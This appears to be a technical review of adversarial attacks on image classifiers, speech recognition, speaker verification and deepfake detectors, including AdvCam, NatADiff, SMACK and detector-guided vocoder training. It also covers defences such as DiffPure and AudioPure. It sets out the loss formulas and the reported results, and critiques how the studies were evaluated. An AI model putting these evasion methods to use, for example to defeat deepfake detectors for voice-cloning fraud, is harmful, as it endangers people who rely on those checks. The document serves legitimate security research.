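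The researchers then showed the successful images one at a time to 130 online participants, who judged whether each was "natural and realistic". The participants judged that 80.7% of AdvCam's images were, compared with 77.3% of PGD's and 19.0% of the patched ones. AdvCam's lead over PGD is 3.4 percentage points, with a stated uncertainty of about 1.5 points on each figure, and the researchers claim only that the two are equally hard to notice.

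Two design choices weaken the 80.7% result. Participants saw no unaltered photographs, so nobody knows how often they would have accepted a real one. The style images also came from the same category as the photographs, so a mailbox took on the texture of another mailbox. The result is therefore not evidence that people would overlook the stains and snow on AdvCam's road signs.

For the printed tests, the researchers photographed an object with a phone, computed the alteration, printed it on ordinary paper, and took 20 photographs from various angles and distances. VGG-19 classified a printed wood texture as a street sign, a jersey with a Pikachu logo as an Irish terrier, and a traffic sign with three kinds of stain as a barbershop. PGD worked on the wood only when it could change each pixel by half of the full range, which made the pattern obvious, and it failed on the jersey even then.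 The paper shows photographs on which AdvCam succeeded but gives no success rate for the printed tests. The tests also used a classifier of single photographs, so they don't show how a car's vision system, which receives a stream of images, would respond.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined a class of adversarial examples with no size limit. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

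$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O}:\ o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

An ordinary adversarial example $x$ must also lie within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified original $x'$ with the same true label. Every ordinary adversarial example is therefore also an unrestricted one, but AdvCam's stained signs count only as unrestricted because they lie far outside the usual limits.

Without a small $\epsilon$, an image does not automatically have the same label as an original, so someone has to check $o(x)$. This is easy if the attack does not change the object. In one of AdvCam's examples, changes to a price tag made VGG-19 classify a revolver as toilet tissue, but the revolver stayed the same. For a repainted or newly generated object, a second classifier could check the label, but *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that a classifier can give an image the right label even if it does not look realistic to a person. That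 leaves human judges, whose answers depend on what they are asked. The AdvCam participants judged whether a picture looked natural, but an altered mailbox could look natural and no longer look like a mailbox.

### Searching the inputs of a GAN

Song and colleagues generated their images from scratch. They first trained a class-conditional GAN, whose generator $g$ takes a label $y$ as well as random noise $z$. With the label "3" it draws a 3, and the noise determines the slant, thickness and shape. They then kept the generator fixed and searched for noise that produced a 3 which the target model would misread. The search lowered three losses:

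$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f\big(\tilde y\mid g(z,y)\big)+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(y\mid g(z,y)\big)$$

The first term favors images that the target model $f$ mislabels as $\tilde y$. The second keeps the $m$ noise values close to a random starting point $z^0$, because the search might otherwise end at the same image every time. The third uses a second classifier $c$, trained along with the GAN, to keep the image in its intended class. A variant of the attack also adds a small perturbation to the generated image.

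The researchers attribute the attack's success to the same linear arithmetic that explains the fast gradient sign method. The attack makes small changes to the noise values instead of the pixels, so the changes affect the handwriting.

Five online workers labelled each image, with the option of answering that it showed nothing valid, and the majority answer became the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority answer matched the true label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure was reliable for this simple task.

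The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the classification of certain images. At a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the proofs guaranteed that perturbation attacks could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. For each classifier, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit. People recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The guarantees still hold because they cover only small changes to existing images.

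For the digit 1, people recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images, below the averages. For roughly half of these images, the classifier may have been right to reject the label "1", since people did too.

The attack also worked on adversarially trained classifiers. Its success rates, again counting only images that people recognised, were 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on photographed house numbers and 91.1% on faces labelled as male or female. PGD achieved 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% on the same classifiers, but it was limited to small perturbations, so the comparison mainly shows how much that limit had protected these models. The attack transferred less well to five other classifiers, which were misled by between 4.9% and 22.9% of the recognised MNIST images, and by between 15.1% and 37.0% with the added perturbation.

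People could recognise most of the digits, but they could often tell which images were artificial. When shown a synthetic image and a real one, they correctly identified the synthetic image 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two certified classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing. PGD images perturbed enough to fool the classifiers at a similar rate were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.

### Steering a diffusion model

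Researchers have since largely moved to diffusion models, which produce better images than GANs and train more stably. Song's search repeatedly changed the starting noise and regenerated the image. With a diffusion model, the attacker can intervene much more often, adding a small change that favours the wrong label after each denoising step, without retraining the model. Later steps remove some of what the attacker added, so the changes must be strong enough to still cause the wrong label without spoiling the picture.

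Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, control this balance with momentum and a switch. The attacker describes the picture in a text prompt and chooses the wrong label $\tilde y$. After each denoising step, VENOM computes the gradient $g_t$ of the classifier's log-probability for that label, averages it with earlier gradients, and adds the result to $z_{t-1}$, the compressed form in which the diffusion model stores the unfinished image:

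$$v_t=\beta v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)g_t,\qquad z^{*}_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,v_t$$

Here $s$ sets the strength and $\beta$ sets the weight of earlier gradients. The steps count down, so $v_{t+1}$ comes from the previous step. The switch stops the steering as soon as the classifier outputs the wrong label, and restarts it if later denoising undoes the effect.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that steering image generation by a classifier's gradient alone adds little more than an ordinary small perturbation to the picture. They wanted images closer to the natural photographs that classifiers mislabel, often because the photograph contains something typical of another class. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a school bus beside a snowbank as a snowplough. NatADiff therefore steers towards images that combine features of the true class and the mistaken one.

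At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise $\hat n$ in the unfinished image $x_t$. The difference $v_y=\hat n(x_t,y)-\hat n(x_t)$ between its estimates with and without a prompt for the true class shows how to make the image more like that class. A prompt that names both classes gives a second direction, $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$, in the same way. NatADiff mixes the two and adds the gradient $g$ of the classifier's log-probability for the wrong label:

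$$\hat n_{\text{new}}=\hat n(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y}-s\,\sigma_t\,g$$

The weight $\mu$ shifts the image from the true class alone towards the combination, $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the two prompts, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. To compute $g$, NatADiff first estimates the finished image, then averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies, such as crops and rotations. The averaging mostly cancels out pixel patterns that work only in one exact position. NatADiff also returns to noisier versions of the image at some steps and denoises them again, so that the diffusion model can repair damage. One image takes about 103 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for PGD.

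Both systems use Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. Its denoising network is mostly convolutional, with attention layers that bring in the prompt, so the generator is not a pure transformer. Several of the targets are. Both teams developed attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested the images on other classifiers:

| Classifier | VENOM | Gradient steering alone | NatADiff, random wrong label | NatADiff, similar wrong label |
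|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the surrogate | 99.2% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| Inception-v3, convolutional | 50.4% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 68.3% |
| Vision transformer | 35.0% | 25.8% | 36.8% | 45.3% |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 34.7% | 31.4% | 55.3% | 65.3% |

The VENOM column comes from Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Collins and colleagues. The two groups used different vision transformers and different adversarially trained models. For the last column, NatADiff chose the wrong label whose name was closest in meaning to the true one, such as a similar breed of dog. Collins and colleagues admit that such mistakes can be trivial.

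Collins and colleagues tested four transformers, and the largest, ViT-H, was the hardest to mislead. The other three misclassified 45.3%, 49.0% and 52.3% of the images with random labels. Images made with similar labels, using ViT-H as the surrogate, misled ViT-H 99.6% of the time and the other eight classifiers between 63.9% and 68.6% of the time, so the attack also transfers from a transformer to convolutional networks.

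The teams measured image quality with automated scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall features of two sets of images, and lower scores are better. VENOM scored 14.5 against pictures that the same diffusion model made without an attack, while three rival methods scored between 21.3 and 34.3. VENOM also had the lowest score, 0.058, on LPIPS, a learned measure of the visible difference between two images.

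NatADiff's FID, measured against real ImageNet photographs, was 66.5 with random labels and 51.4 with similar ones. These figures are not comparable with VENOM's because the reference images differ. They also do not show that the images are realistic, since a set of real photographs scored 58.0, worse than NatADiff's 51.4. On the Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, NatADiff scored 26.0 with random labels and 43.2 with similar ones, while the real photographs scored 55.0.

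### Does the image still show its class?

Collins and colleagues asked 22 people whether each of 60 images developed on ResNet-50 contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. They chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%.

Most of the images therefore passed, but the test was lenient. Participants chose from suggested answers, which is easier than naming an object unprompted. The test also covered only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people do badly on categories such as dog breeds. The failure rate for the other 852 classes could be higher.

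Even a 9% failure rate inflates the success rates. If a picture of a tiger turns into a picture of a tiger cat, a classifier that outputs "tiger cat" is correct, but the test counts it as misled. Subtracting these failures from the successes would lower NatADiff's 96.9% success rate on ResNet-50 to about 88%. The effect on transfer success rates could be larger, because any good classifier would recognise what the failed images show.

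Automated scores can fail to detect when a generated image shows the wrong object. When Collins and colleagues raised the weight $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and both FID and the Inception Score improved slightly. But at high values of $\mu$, some pictures contained both objects, and in others the wrong object had replaced the right one. The scores improved because these pictures were clear, even though their content was wrong. The researchers chose a low weight after inspecting images by eye.

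Damaged images can raise the success rate too. NatADiff's highest average, 73.2%, came from attacks on ViT-H with random labels, which also had its worst quality scores. Collins and colleagues themselves say that visible artefacts inflated the result. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report the same problem with rival methods, two of which produced invalid images in nearly half of cases. They conclude that only white-box success rates are reliable unless people remove the bad images by hand. But their paper reports automated scores and no human study for VENOM's own images.

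Generated images also need a different baseline from photographs. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images of ImageNet classes without any attack, and ResNet-50 classified only 40% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 72% after they removed ambiguous labels such as "drake" and "black widow", so 28% of the images were still "misclassified" without an attack. VENOM's 35.0% on a vision transformer is not far above that, though the two figures come from different classifiers.

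The 5.7% baseline in NatADiff's results table is the average error on real photographs. Images steered by gradient alone are probably a better comparison, since they barely differ from unattacked ones. Classifiers other than the surrogate misclassified between 25.8% and 35.0% of these gradient-steered images. With random labels, NatADiff's rates on the same classifiers were 11 to 25 percentage points higher. The attack does transfer, but much of its apparent success may come from images that were hard to classify anyway.

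### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training on small perturbations gives little protection against these images. NatADiff's images with random labels misled the adversarially trained ResNet 55.3% of the time and a larger, undefended ResNet 56.5% of the time. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a newer attack that alters existing photographs. The attack encodes a photograph in Stable Diffusion's compressed form, separates coarse structure from fine detail, and perturbs only the coarse part. The resulting images misled four adversarially trained classifiers between 56.5% and 65.6% of the time. These results are to be expected, because the classifiers were trained to resist faint pixel changes, not changes to shapes or scenery.

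Purification cleans an image before the classifier receives it. DiffPure, the best-known version for images, adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise masks a faint perturbation, and the model fills in what a natural image would probably have there. An adversarial feature that is a visible object or texture can remain after this process because it can look like part of a natural image.

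The tests by Collins and colleagues fit this explanation. DiffPure cut PGD's success rate on ResNet-50 from 99.4% to 21.9%, but cut NatADiff's only from 96.9% to 56.3% with random labels and from 99.3% to 71.3% with similar ones. The success rate of gradient steering alone fell from 99.6% to 35.0%, which supports their view that gradient steering mostly hides a small perturbation in a generated picture. A simpler defence, averaging the classifier's outputs over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the image, cut gradient steering's rate to 35.2% but left NatADiff's at 85.7%.

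Purification also causes errors. PGD images generated against ResNet-50 hardly affected ViT-H, which misclassified 10.5% of them, about the same rate as for clean photographs. After DiffPure, it misclassified 21.3%. Some of NatADiff's remaining success may therefore be due to errors caused by the purifier, and a defender who uses DiffPure on every image will misclassify more clean images.

Papers on newer attacks report smaller losses in success rate. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers a diffusion model by the classifier's gradient and can also blend in parts of a reference photograph. DiffPure lowered its success rate on Inception-v3 by 18.7 points, from 93.4%. Pan and colleagues report a loss of only 6.8 points, from 96.4%, on Mixer-B, a classifier that is neither convolutional nor a transformer.

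The tests differ too much for these figures to show that IDATA resists purification better than ScoreAdv or NatADiff. All four teams also tested an older attack called DiffAttack. DiffPure lowered its success rate by 13.9 points in the tests by Pan and colleagues, 34.1 in those by Huang and Tang, 38.0 in the VENOM paper and 46.6 in the NatADiff paper. The classifier and the details of the purifier evidently matter as much as the attack.

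## SMACK: speech synthesis that misleads transcription and speaker recognition

Attackers can alter speech, like photographs, either with a perturbation too faint to notice or with an obvious change that passes as ordinary. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner added faint noise to recordings so that a transcription system output sentences they had chosen. SMACK, published in 2023, uses a speech synthesis model to repeat the same words with different pitch and timing, without adding noise, until the target model gets them wrong.

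### Faint noise in a recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that converts speech to text, with white-box access. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. Many sequences of frames produce the same text, because the system merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With "-" for a blank, both "hhel-lo" and "heel-lo" become "hello". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the sequences that produce it, and its negative logarithm is the CTC loss. The attack looked for a perturbation $\delta$ of the recording $x$ that made the chosen phrase $t$ likely:

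$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \mathrm{CTC}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Here $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording. Each time the search succeeded, the researchers lowered the limit $\tau$ and continued.

They tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong phrases, and every attempt produced the exact target phrase. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech or output nothing for a spoken sentence.

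None of these adversarial examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. MP3 compression or slight random noise stopped the basic version from working, and surviving compression required a perturbation about 15 decibels louder. Each example also took about an hour to compute.

### Prosody as something to vary

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, syllable length and stress of speech. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compares three recordings of "will you tell me why", in which the word "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in the angry version, 186 in the happy one and 225 in the sad one. Such recordings differ greatly when compared sample by sample, so a norm limit would rule them out, but a listener understands the same words in all of them.

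SMACK's generator is an adapted transformer-based text-to-speech model. It takes the text $t_0$ of the original sentence, the original recording $x_0$ and a list of numbers $p$, the prosody vector, and produces new speech:

$$x^*=G(t_0,x_0,p)$$

The text determines the words, and the generator extracts the speaker's general tone of voice from the recording. The vector $p$ controls the prosody from moment to moment by mixing patterns that the model learned from over 1,000 hours of English speech. An attention module aligns these patterns with the text, and a final network turns the result into sound. The attacker can change only $p$, which keeps the output close to how a person might speak.

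SMACK is a black-box attack, so it has no access to the target's gradients. It synthesises a set of candidates, submits them to the target, and uses the best ones to make the next set. It first explores a wide range of prosody with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and randomly alters candidates, and then refines the best candidate in small steps. The score that guides the search combines closeness to the attacker's goal with an automated rating of how natural the speech sounds.

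A transcription system returns only text, and the number of wrong letters is a poor measure of how close the attack is to its target. "Book" is two edits away from both "back" and "ok", but it sounds much more like "back". SMACK therefore also compares how the current and desired transcripts sound. The search is easier against a speaker recognition system because it returns a decision and a confidence score.

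### Tests on seven systems

For the transcription tests, Yu and colleagues took 500 recordings and chose five target phrases for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly.

| Transcription system | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7% | 1,386 |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3% | 1,275 |
| Google | 81.8% | 1,149 |
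| Microsoft Azure | 84.2% | 1,067 |
| iFlytek | 90.6% | 908 |

SMACK's average success rate was 84.9%, with 1,157 queries. On 100 of the same pairs of recording and target phrase, an older black-box attack that adds noise needed 9,620 queries. But some of the target phrases kept part of the original sentence, and success fell as the target became less like the original in spelling or sound. Carlini and Wagner's attack can turn any sentence into any other, but SMACK can't. In a separate test with voice commands, success ranged from 100% for "open the door" to 73.3% for a longer command to transfer money.

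SMACK tried to make two speaker recognition systems mistake the speaker for a particular enrolled person. It succeeded 99.2% of the time, with an average of 848 queries. FAKEBOB, an earlier attack that adds noise, succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,766. Both speaker recognition systems were old designs, from 2000 and 2010. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that the field has since moved to deep neural networks, so the 99.2% success rate is weak evidence of how SMACK would perform against current systems.

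*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested SMACK independently. Recordings made to mislead Google's service also misled some other commercial systems, sometimes including Samsung's assistant Bixby. The survey confirms that the hidden command has to resemble the sentence a listener hears.

### What listeners heard

Yu and colleagues asked 168 people to write down what they heard and to rate its quality from 1 to 5. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct text. It was 2.15% for original recordings, 4.68% for SMACK's and 18.8% for examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The quality ratings, in the same order, were 3.77, 3.58 and 1.89. The test used only four recordings of each kind, so the choice of noisy recordings may have widened the gap.

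Listeners could therefore still make out the words, but prosody also conveys meaning. In "I can meet you on Tuesday", stressing "can" answers a different question from stressing "Tuesday". The participants didn't judge emphasis, mood or whether a statement had become a question, so a listener could write down every word correctly and still misunderstand the speaker.

The voice test was also incomplete because nobody compared SMACK's speech with the original speaker's, so the study doesn't establish that the voice stayed the same. Participants instead compared SMACK's speech with a real recording of the person the system had mistaken it for, and decided whether the two speakers were the same. They were wrong or unsure 7.82% of the time, compared with 4.6% for ordinary recordings of two different people. SMACK evidently misled the systems without imitating the victim.

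### Playback through the air

SMACK survived playback better than attacks that add noise, probably because it doesn't depend on fine detail that a room distorts. Yu and colleagues played the recordings through a loudspeaker to four phones:

| Attack | Success at 50 cm | Success at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| SMACK | 56.8% | 30.4% |
| FAKEBOB | 33.7% | 12.8% |
| Older black-box transcription attack | 23.6% | 4.7% |

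Part of the loss at two metres came from the room, since only 56.7% of ordinary recordings were transcribed correctly at that distance. With background noise about as loud as the speech, SMACK's success fell to 12.3%. Allowing for the room's echoes when making the adversarial recordings raised success at 50 centimetres to 64.7% but made no difference at two metres.

### Detecting altered prosody

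Yu and colleagues tried one detector that looks for inconsistencies over time in a recording's transcription. Its area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.92 for recordings with added noise but only 0.534 for SMACK's. A speech deepfake detector also classified 113 of 120 SMACK recordings as real.

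*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later detector, TRAIT, that did much better. TRAIT uses intermediate versions of a model saved during training. It gives each new input to all these versions and measures how far their outputs differ from the finished model's. Adversarial inputs produce a different pattern of disagreement from ordinary ones, and TRAIT learns the ordinary pattern without any adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues report that it caught more than 97% of adversarial inputs in tests of 12 attacks, including SMACK, while wrongly rejecting 1% of ordinary inputs. Only someone who has kept the intermediate versions can use TRAIT, which usually means the model's developer.

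### When a false transcript changes the speaker's identity

A voice assistant may both transcribe a command and check who is speaking, so an attack on the transcription could fail if it also made the speaker unrecognisable. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter recordings of up to 109 speakers so that DeepSpeech output each of 16 phrases. They then checked whether two modern speaker recognition models still matched the recordings to the right people. They set the threshold so that each model wrongly matched different people in 0.1% of cases.

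Both models matched every recording of "yes" and "open the door", and 97% and 98% of the recordings of "call emergency services". The rates fell to 44% and 72% for a 19-word sentence full of consonant clusters. A speaker check would therefore offer little protection against a recording of the device's owner that had been altered to contain a short command.

Dar and colleagues attribute the drift partly to phonetics. They report that hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" are especially unstable, while phrases rich in vowels are more stable. But in their results, length seems to matter more. "Shhh she sees the sea fish", which is mostly hissing sounds, still gave match rates of 99% and 100%. Longer phrases also need a louder perturbation, which alone could make a voice harder to recognise. The study used white-box access, didn't play the audio through the air, and didn't test SMACK.

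### Attacks on speech tokenizers

Many newer speech systems begin with a speech tokenizer, which converts sound into a sequence of units for a language model. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attack this stage with a method called T-SemAttack. It returns to added noise but doesn't aim for a particular sentence. It makes the internal representation of the altered speech as different as possible from that of the original, on several surrogate encoders $f_k$ at once:

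$$\min_\delta\ \sum_k \cos\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{psy}}(x,\delta)+\lambda_2\|\delta\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{psy}}$ penalises only noise that the speech would not hide.

T-SemAttack transferred well to transcription systems that had not served as surrogates. On English recordings of a single speaker, seven such systems had an average word error rate of 2.5% without an attack, 3.6% with random noise of similar loudness and 40.6% with T-SemAttack. On Chinese recordings, error rates under attack ranged from 6.3% for one commercial service to 144.6% for an open model. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to directions of change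 that disturb several encoders at once, and say random noise rarely follows such directions.

The noise is audible. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the background noise of a café and aim only to keep the recording usable. On a scale from 0 to 5, twenty listeners rated the altered recordings 3.01 for sound quality and 4.32 for whether the words still matched. Since the attacker can't choose the transcript, the method is better suited to blocking transcription than to issuing false commands. It could also protect speakers, because three speech synthesis systems did much worse at cloning a voice from the altered recordings.

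### Cleaning the input

Defenders can clean recordings before they reach the model, as purification does for images. Zhang and colleagues tried several such methods on VibeVoice, an open transcription model:

| Defence | How it works | Word error rate under T-SemAttack | Word error rate with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 103.9% | 3.9% |
| Quantising | Rounds each sample to a coarser scale | 73.4% | 3.0% |
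| Mel reconstruction | Keeps a summary of the frequencies and rebuilds the sound from it | 59.0% | 6.6% |
| Resampling | Lowers the sampling rate and raises it again, which removes high frequencies | 55.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepFilterNet3 | Removes noise with a neural network | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| AudioPure | Adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model | 21.6% | 8.7% |

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which works on audio the way DiffPure works on images. AudioPure gave the best protection here, but it more than doubled the error rate on speech with random noise.

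Most of AudioPure's protection may come from the noise it adds to audio before removing it again. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. An attack raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. AudioPure reduced it to 3.85%, while adding the noise without removing it reduced it to 4.05% in about a tenth of the time.

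The results change when the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole system. The EER was then 41.6% with simple added noise and 10.4% with AudioPure. The denoising step, which seemed almost useless in the earlier test, may therefore help against a better-informed attacker, but it may only make gradients harder to compute. Bai and colleagues' method, which learns what noise to add, did slightly better than AudioPure, with an EER of 9.35%. AudioPure raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 1.25% to 2.90% and made recordings sound noticeably worse.

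Compression is another way to discard a perturbation. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested neural codecs, which reduce sound to codes from a learned list and then rebuild it. A PGD attack had raised the word error rate of Whisper, a transcription model, from 5.3% to 38.5%. Three neural codecs lowered the error rate to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while MP3 lowered it only to 19.6%.

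A standard attack that took the codecs into account was weak, so it made them look stronger than they were. It ignored the step that chooses the nearest code, which is abrupt and has no useful gradient. When Prescott and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth mixture of codes during the search, errors rose substantially. An attacker can also perturb the codec's compressed form directly. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) found that such perturbations survive compression because a codec is designed to preserve its own codes.

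Training the tokenizer to resist attacks is an alternative to cleaning. Zhang and colleagues trained one, ROSETok, to give noisy speech the same representation as clean speech, then trained it further on T-SemAttack's examples. In a test of understanding spoken commands under the same attack, ROSETok scored 77.9, while the best existing tokenizer they tested scored 35.0. ROSETok may do less well against attacks it wasn't trained on.

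Most of these defences try to remove or ignore a small disturbance added to the speech. SMACK alters the speech itself, and resampling or denoising leaves pitch and timing largely intact, so cleaning would probably do little against it. Yu and colleagues suggest training on altered prosody, or checking for acoustic signs that a live person is speaking. A better speech deepfake detector might also catch SMACK's synthetic output, but the detector should probably run before any cleaning. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that purification that helps transcription can erase the subtle traces of synthesis these detectors need.

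## Synthetic speech trained to pass as real

Yu and colleagues designed SMACK to mislead transcription and speaker recognition systems, but its recordings also mostly got past a speech deepfake detector. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) targeted detectors directly. They used a detector to train a speech synthesiser to produce speech that the detector tends to classify as real. Earlier attacks, such as the learned filters Malafide and Malacopula, alter the sound after synthesis, whereas the new synthesiser needs no extra step and runs as fast as the original.

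Such speech would be useful for fraud. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes a 2019 case in which criminals cloned a German chief executive's voice and persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000.

### From text to sound

Many speech synthesisers use two models. The first turns text into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the speech has in each frequency band at each moment. The second, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. For voice cloning, *Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a third model that summarises a person's voice from sample recordings and passes the summary to the spectrogram model.

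Cui and colleagues produced their spectrograms with an extended version of FastSpeech 2, a transformer whose attention layers let the pronunciation of a word depend on the rest of the sentence. The model predicts the length, pitch and loudness of each speech sound, then outputs the whole spectrogram at once.

A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency band but not how the waves line up in time, so the vocoder has to fill in the missing detail. The vocoder here was BigVGAN, a GAN with up to 112 million parameters (Lee, Ping and colleagues, *BigVGAN*, 2022). Although it learned only from clean speech, it also works well for unfamiliar voices, other languages and music. Its output still contains small traces of synthesis that a detector can learn to recognise.

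### Adding a detector to the vocoder's loss

The researchers first trained the synthesiser in the normal way on LibriTTS, using about 260 hours of English speech from 1,158 speakers. They then trained three detectors, RawNet2, TSSD and AASIST, to distinguish LibriTTS recordings from the synthesiser's output. Finally, they froze FastSpeech 2 and the detectors and continued training only the vocoder, with a new loss:

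$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_V+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\log\big(1-D(V(A(t)))\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ turns the text $t$ into a spectrogram, $V$ turns the spectrogram into sound, and $D$ is the detector's estimated probability that the sound is synthetic. $\mathcal{L}_V$ is the vocoder's ordinary loss, which preserves speech quality, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the detector's output.

The part in square brackets increases with the probability the detector gives that a fake clip is synthetic. It is 0.1 at a probability of 10%, 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. The gradient passes back through the frozen detector and is used to adjust the vocoder so that this probability falls. AdvGAN's generator learns from a frozen classifier in much the same way.

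Cui and colleagues trained one vocoder against the RawNet2 detector and another against both RawNet2 and TSSD, with a loss term for each detector. They used AASIST only for testing.

### What the error rates mean for 2,000 clips

The equal error rates rose sharply for all three detectors:

| Detector | Original vocoder | Vocoder trained against RawNet2 | Vocoder trained against RawNet2 and TSSD |
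|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 5.8% | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| TSSD | 3.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| AASIST | 0.85% | 21.1% | 23.3% |

A detector gives each clip a score, and clips that score above a chosen threshold count as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips flagged.

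Suppose RawNet2 receives 1,000 real clips and 1,000 fake ones. At an EER of 5.8%, it flags 58 of the real clips as fake and accepts 58 of the fakes as real, for 116 errors in total. At 43.9%, it gets 439 of each kind wrong, or 878 in total, compared with about 1,000 for guessing. AASIST still does much better than guessing, but its total errors rise from about 17 to 466, and it now accepts almost a quarter of the fakes.

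For a detector already in use, the EER can understate the harm. To calculate it after an attack, researchers choose a new threshold, using their knowledge of which clips are fake. A defender who doesn't know about the attack would keep the old one. Cui and colleagues also report RawNet2's individual decisions on speech from the vocoder trained against two detectors, apparently at its usual threshold. RawNet2 flagged 5.4% of the real clips and only 7.3% of the fakes. With 1,000 clips of each kind, 927 fakes would pass, and a flagged clip would be only slightly more likely to be fake than real. (The average of RawNet2's accuracy on real and fake clips would then be 51%, but the paper gives 55%, which probably comes from a different threshold.)

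The attack transferred well between detectors. Even when only RawNet2 was used to train the vocoder, TSSD's EER rose by 34.9 percentage points, slightly more than RawNet2's 33.3. But all three detectors were trained on the same real recordings and speech from the same synthesiser. An attacker could not assume that an unknown commercial detector had been trained on such similar data.

### Quality and the listening test

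The altered vocoders also produced speech closer to real recordings. Cui and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet audio distance, the audio counterpart of the FID score for images. A lower distance is better, and it fell from 31.25 for the original vocoder to 22.95 for the one trained against RawNet2 and 17.81 for the one trained against both detectors.

Twenty expert listeners then rated how realistic the speech sounded. They rated both altered vocoders above the original but below real speech. The paper gives the ratings only in a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

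Cui and colleagues suggest that some of the traces that detectors pick up also sound unpleasant to people, so removing them improves the speech. Earlier work supports this idea. Saito, Takamichi and Saruwatari (2017), in *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Incorporating Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a synthesiser to deceive a discriminator and obtained more natural speech. They noted that the discriminator could be regarded as a detector of synthetic speech. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) describes a similar method, in which adding a detector's loss to a synthesiser's training deceived the detector and improved quality.

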